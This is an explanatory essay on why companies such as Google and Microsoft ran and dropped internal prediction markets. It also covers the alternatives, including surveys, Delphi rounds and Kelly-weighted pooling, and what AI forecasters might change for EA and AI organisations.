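Some markets ended when the people who looked after them left. HP ran its market with academics from the California Institute of Technology, and Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin infer that HP stopped using it once the collaboration ended. They are more definite that Google's first market, Prophit, ended after its main advocates left. Astral Codex Ten gives the same explanation for Prophit and adds that nobody who remained really knew what to do with it.

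Sources differ on when Google's market ended. Schwarz and Taylor say that Google ran it from 2005 to 2007, but a summary of Schwarz's later essay, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), says that Google abandoned the project in 2011. Trading may have declined some years before the project formally ended.

A sponsor's departure explains the timing of a market's closure better than the reason for it. Companies usually find someone to take over work that managers depend on, but nobody at Google seems to have depended on Prophit's prices enough to take over the market.

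Gleangen, Google's second internal prediction market, ran under much better conditions than the first. Schwarz and Taylor describe how a small team built it in less than a year. Employees could click once to say that the current forecast was too high or too low, and the software turned their predictions into bids and asks. By December 2021 Google had collected over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, about seven times the number of traders recorded in the first market. Gleangen's main problem therefore can't have been a shortage of traders or awkward software.

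The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to Gleangen, the company's internal prediction market, when making decisions. Its most popular use was among ordinary staff who wanted to know when they would have to go back to the office, and a few people consulted it about their careers. Only a few employees gave these accounts, and they would not necessarily know what an executive had read. But their accounts match the summary of Schwarz's 2024 essay, according to which Gleangen succeeded in collecting predictions but had trouble turning them into something decision-makers could act on.

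Schwarz thinks the choice of questions was part of the problem. In a passage quoted in mfro's thread, he recalls asking whether Google would build large language models into Gmail by spring 2023, and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) its next LaMDA model would have. Executives would have preferred to know whether Microsoft would do the same with Outlook, and how big the next GPT model would be. He argues that forecasts of a company's own progress are hard to act on because complicated operations and management politics get in the way. He thinks forecasts about competitors largely avoid both problems.

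The advice to run markets on competitors would avoid two problems that arose elsewhere. A pessimistic forecast about a rival's project embarrasses nobody at the company, and traders can do little to change the result. But employees know much less about a rival's plans than about their own company's, so these markets would lose much of the private knowledge that was the reason for asking employees. The same lack of knowledge weakened Microsoft's markets on outside events. The idea was also not new at Google, where about a fifth of the markets in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's data were on outside news, including what Apple would launch.

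Gleangen appears to still be running. According to a passage from the essay quoted in mfro's thread, its team was still trying in August 2024 to make it a useful source for senior management. Schwarz, its founder, calls it "Google's current internal prediction market" in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). He left Google in 2022, so the most recent evidence does not come from the company itself.

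## What the authors recommended, and what it means for EA and AI organisations

All three authors advised Upstart not to start a company-wide market. They disagreed about why, so they wrote three separate conclusions. Much of the disagreement was over how much Upstart could learn from other firms' decisions to stop running their markets.

Sempere assumes that companies adopt methods that are clearly worth using. He compares this to the efficient market hypothesis, which implies that obvious bargains on the stock market disappear because somebody buys them. If internal markets were as good as advertised, firms would have kept them after the first trials, and the practice would have spread quickly because employees take what they know to new jobs. But capable firms, including Google and Microsoft, tried internal markets and stopped, so he infers that the markets are probably not clearly worth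 using.

Yagudin thinks the first premise is obviously false, because many good management techniques are little known or little used, management is still improving, and start-ups make money by improving it. Lifland is somewhere in between; he thinks companies are fairly inefficient, but is unsure whether they are inefficient enough for Upstart to disregard what other companies did. Managers might have neglected a useful market because it undermined their value, or because nobody could measure the improvement.

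Much depends on that premise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Upstart thinks an internal market has a 50% chance of being worth running, and that firms drop 95% of the markets that aren't. If firms drop only 10% of the worthwhile markets, then learning that a firm dropped its market lowers the chance that the market was worthwhile from 50% to about 10%. If they drop 60% of the worthwhile markets, the chance falls only to 39%. The known closures fit the second case better, because a worthwhile market can also lose its sponsor or annoy senior management.

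The second premise was also out of date about Google, which was already running Gleangen when Sempere wrote, though Google's executives seem to have paid little attention to it.

A reader on the EA Forum asked how likely it was that the true explanation had nothing to do with the four requirements. Lifland's gut estimate was 25%, made up of 15% for the possibility that markets are undervalued and most firms were wrong to drop them, and 10% for a cause nobody had listed. Sempere also estimated 25%. That leaves 75% for the requirements, but they cover cost, usefulness, participation and side effects, so they include almost every way a market could fail.

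### Whether the law was the real obstacle

One commenter, addressed as Jotto, thought the biggest long-term obstacle was that real-money prediction markets were illegal. The commenter also blamed the law for many of the other problems, and expected that a large legal industry would improve software and question-writing. Officials would then be unable to ignore the forecasts, just as central bankers cannot ignore the stock market.

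Someone replied that the US regulator probably has no authority over internal markets that use play money, and that the rules had been less of an obstacle in the European Union. Using play money also doesn't seem to ruin accuracy. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) writes that he showed in an experiment more than 20 years ago that real money isn't necessary. He has earned his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he has an interest in the claim, but Koch's market was also accurate without paying traders.

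The law could still have held internal markets back indirectly, by keeping the whole industry small. The industry's growth since then has tested this. Kalshi and Polymarket, two public markets that take real money, now handle billions of dollars a month. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that the industry went from handling $1.2 billion a month to over $20 billion within a year. If Jotto is right, institutions should be starting to rely on the markets' forecasts.

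Dan Schwarz, who created Gleangen, looked for signs of this in his Asterisk essay. He found that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume came from sports betting and over 80% of Polymarket's was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. From roughly 194,000 markets, most of them from January 2024 to March 2026, he picked out 6,797 that might be useful to somebody. The table covers four of his five categories.

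| Purpose | Markets | Trading volume | Schwarz's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks, such as wars | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Clear demand, largely through news reports |
| Tracking policy, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Tariff forecasts are useful; little sign of wider use |
| Interpreting news, such as its effect on inflation | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% of volume is on US interest rates, which others already forecast |
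| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds of volume is on the Epstein files |

The fifth category is new information, such as which lab will have the best AI model. Schwarz thought the AI markets were too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision.

The useful markets have not shared in the growth of betting. Their volume peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and was about $466 million when Schwarz wrote. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which made up about a quarter of the sample.

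Schwarz chose which markets counted as useful himself, and he excluded company earnings, which some firms might care about. He also runs FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI forecasts and so competes with prediction markets. But his counterexample to the legal explanation is a good one. Users of Metaculus, where he used to work, don't bet money, and the site has published well-calibrated forecasts for over ten years with very little effect on institutions.

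There is some evidence that companies have begun to use public prediction markets. Chandarana, Ahmed and Digwal (2026) say in *Using prediction market signals to improve forecasting* that banks and financial technology firms use prices from these markets in their forecasting. All three work for EY, a consultancy with an interest in selling advice on the subject.

Companies' other main response has been to restrict their employees' trading. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found in March that few of more than 100 companies had explicit rules on prediction markets. By November, at least half of the largest US banks limited their employees' personal trades, according to Haque's *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (2026).

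None of this suggests that internal markets are reviving. Schwarz told Collier that trading on Polymarket had been heavy for only about 18 months, so institutions may still follow. For now, the legal explanation looks weaker than it did in 2021.

### What each author told Upstart

Sempere was the most negative. He argued that nobody understood well why earlier markets had failed, and that developing the technology would cost too much for a company in another business. He was open to small experiments, such as a game in which all employees play against one person's initial guess.

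Yagudin worried about morale. He also thought Upstart was too small, because markets work best with many skilled people who choose to take part. He would rather select managers who are excellent with conventional tools. But he suggested that Upstart might consider a niche market or forecasting tournament for engineers and data scientists, who could forecast how long tasks would take or how much a new source of data would improve the company's models.

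Lifland suggested that Upstart get forecasts of economic trends from a site such as Metaculus. For internal questions, he would start with whatever took the least time and was least likely to hurt morale, such as one anonymous round of forecasts on the value of a project. If that went well, Upstart could try a small market on similarly harmless questions, and only later ask about project timelines. He thought a company might get much of the benefit by encouraging people to justify decisions with numerical predictions and letting everyone comment on them.

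Yagudin would consider starting with task deadlines, because Microsoft's schedule markets were accurate and he expected little trouble in teams that already estimate their tasks together. Lifland would leave deadlines until last, which is safer for a company without such teams because Google's deadline markets were too optimistic.

### Other ways to get a forecast

Yagudin and colleagues preferred outside forecasters for questions that need little inside knowledge. In 2021 they estimated that a Metaculus tournament would cost $1,000 to $5,000, and that attracting traders to a single Polymarket question would take a subsidy of $500 to $3,000. Good Judgment, a firm whose forecasters have strong track records, was much more expensive but offered confidentiality and consistent quality. They also suggested some smaller consultancies, including their own, Samotsvety Forecasting, so they stood to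 gain from this advice.

A company can also hold a forecasting tournament, which scores people on the probabilities they state. Yagudin and colleagues quote Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% but teams of top forecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. Few companies could assemble a team like that, so the comparison with ordinary teams, which favours markets, is probably more relevant to them. Like markets, tournaments encourage gambles if only the top performers win prizes, and competition discourages people from sharing their reasoning.

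Surveys are even cheaper. A company can email a form or hang a large sheet of paper on a wall for staff to write their answers on. But a simple average gives a careless answer the same weight as an expert's.

The Delphi method takes a little more work. People forecast anonymously, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Anonymity should stop the most confident people from dominating, as they often do in meetings. Yagudin and colleagues suggest combining the Delphi method with automatic betting, in which people enter only their probabilities and a program bets for them. The program sizes the bets using the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing what share of one's money to stake so that the money grows fastest in the long run.

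*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that the price in such a market is the average of everyone's forecasts, weighted by how much money each person has. If two people with 100 points each put the chance of an event at 80% and 40%, the pooled forecast is 60%, and the program bets at that price.

| | First person | Second person |
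|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 40% |
| Bet | 50 points on Yes | 33 points on No |
| Points if the event happens | 133 | 67 |
| Points if it does not | 50 | 150 |

If the event happens, each person's points are multiplied by their own forecast divided by the pooled one. The first person ends with 100 × 0.8/0.6, or 133 points, and the second with 100 × 0.4/0.6, or 67. The first person's forecast now has twice the weight of the second's, so if they say 80% and 40% again on the next question, the pooled forecast will be 67%.

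Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the pool can do than its best member. They measure error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Over any series of questions, the pool's total loss exceeds the best member's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that member's starting share of the points. For 20 colleagues who start with equal shares, the limit is about 3.0, which averages 0.03 per question over 100 questions. Over ten questions it averages 0.3, roughly the difference between giving the correct answer 60% and giving it 80%.

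A company that asks only a few questions a year would therefore learn slowly whom to trust, and a lucky guess could double someone's influence. Smaller bets reduce this problem. With bets a fifth as large, the two people would end with about 107 and 93 points.

The theory also assumes that people ignore their own effect on the price, which is unrealistic in a small group. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and expects a single colleague to say 40% can expect her points to grow faster if she enters 70% rather than 80%. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that the company might run the betting secretly, which would remove the incentive to misreport. They give no example of a company that has tried the combined method.

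### The case for small trials

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, broadly agreed with the 2021 report but criticised parts of it on the EA Forum. He objected that it listed only harmful side effects, when a market might also make an organisation more candid, and talking publicly about it might attract recruits who like that culture. One reply conceded that the report should have mentioned such benefits, while another warned that companies have an incentive to pretend to be more candid than they are. Nobody has measured whether these markets increase candour or lower morale, so both effects are about equally speculative.

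Gooen also argued that most new methods fail at first, so researchers would learn more from a few successes than from the average attempt. This seems right, and Koch's small, accurate market is an obvious one to study. Researchers would need to find out whether the company acted on the prices, which would be more informative than another comparison of forecast errors.

His third criticism was that the conclusions treated the choice as all or nothing. A company could instead try a market with a few suitable teams, ask everyone 5 to 20 questions a year, or use a spreadsheet or a whiteboard. One of the authors replied that they did favour small experiments, which fits Sempere and Lifland's advice, but that nobody at Upstart had seemed willing to put in the time to run one. Even a small trial needs someone to write the questions and follow up the answers.

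### EA organisations

Lifland thinks the main obstacles at an average company are employees' lack of interest in predicting and a general reluctance to change things. At an average EA organisation, he thinks they are immature software and the time it takes to write good questions and act on the answers. Many EA organisations are small, so setting up and running a market takes a larger share of their resources.

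According to another commenter, Schwarz, then at Metaculus, recommended in a webinar that a company have more than 10,000 employees to get enough active traders. That can't be a strict minimum, because Koch managed with 57 hand-picked traders, but it makes more sense for a market that relies on volunteers. If 5% of employees took part, a company of 10,000 would have 500 traders and a charity of 20 would have one.

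A small charity also has less need for a market to find out what its staff know, because the director can ask everyone in an afternoon. It would probably do better to have staff write down probabilities or to run an occasional Delphi round, and to use outside forecasters for questions about public events.

### AI companies

Yagudin and colleagues make no claim about AI companies, so any lesson for them is an inference. The biggest AI companies have enough staff for a market, and many of those staff are used to thinking in probabilities. Kubinec's December 2025 newsletter article, *Prediction markets*, cites a report by the news site The Information that Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets, where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Kubinec gives no accuracy figures and no example of a decision that changed because of the market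 prices.

Questions about product launches now carry a risk that Google's first market did not face, because anyone can bet on AI companies' plans. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025) describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December. Schwarz notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. An internal price on a release date would give every employee who saw it information they could use to bet on public markets. An AI company might therefore have to limit who could see the internal market, which would leave that market with fewer traders.

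A staff survey is a cheaper option. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the views of Anthropic's employees with those of US adults in *The AI expectations gap*. In the survey, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults (Zhou 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*), so it reached about as many employees as ever traded in Google's first market.

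Sacher and colleagues wanted to understand disagreements about AI's economic effects, so a company that wants forecasts it can act on would need to change their design. People could easily dispute what counts as a Nobel-level discovery, and nobody will know the answer for years. Anthropic's staff may be better informed than the public, or they may be optimistic about their own industry, as Google's employees were about their own projects. Questions about the coming year would help show which. The AI Digest ran a survey of this type on AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI helped compare the forecasts with what happened.

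### What AI forecasters would change

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model with added software that takes it through a long research process. In his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It answered 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system answered 8.8%, and a top human forecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

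AI forecasting systems have improved quickly. In July 2025, Lu found that the best models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but still did significantly worse than experts. A year later, Alexander judged the best systems and the best people too close to rank. People took the first two places in the latest Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, and an AI system came third. Alexander expected AI to be well ahead by mid-2027 if the trend continued.

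Of the four requirements for an internal market, AI forecasters help most with the first, low running costs. Yagudin and colleagues' low estimate for a single market question was $1,000 in wages, which would buy 125 AI forecasts at $8 each. AI forecasters also remove the need to attract traders. But a company asks its own employees because they know things that outsiders don't. If an engineer privately expects a delay, an AI forecaster can't find that in public sources, or in company files if the engineer never wrote it down.

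The harm to morale should be milder, since no colleagues win or lose, but a widely visible forecast of failure could still embarrass a manager.

The remaining requirement is that questions be worth more to decision-makers than they cost. Cheap forecasts make this easier, and Alexander points out that people can ask an AI about cause and effect without first writing a question that someone can settle later. Schwarz adds that a chatbot can help someone plan how to act on a forecast, which a market price cannot do. This advantage is real, although Schwarz has an interest in the argument because his company sells such systems.

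A company could also improve its internal markets by using AI forecasts as opening prices. This would avoid the careless starting values that distorted Ford's markets on car features. Employees would then need to trade only when they had information that the forecast didn't reflect.

Whether managers would act on the result is less certain. Alexander doubts that the public and politicians would, and he gives himself as an example. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question.
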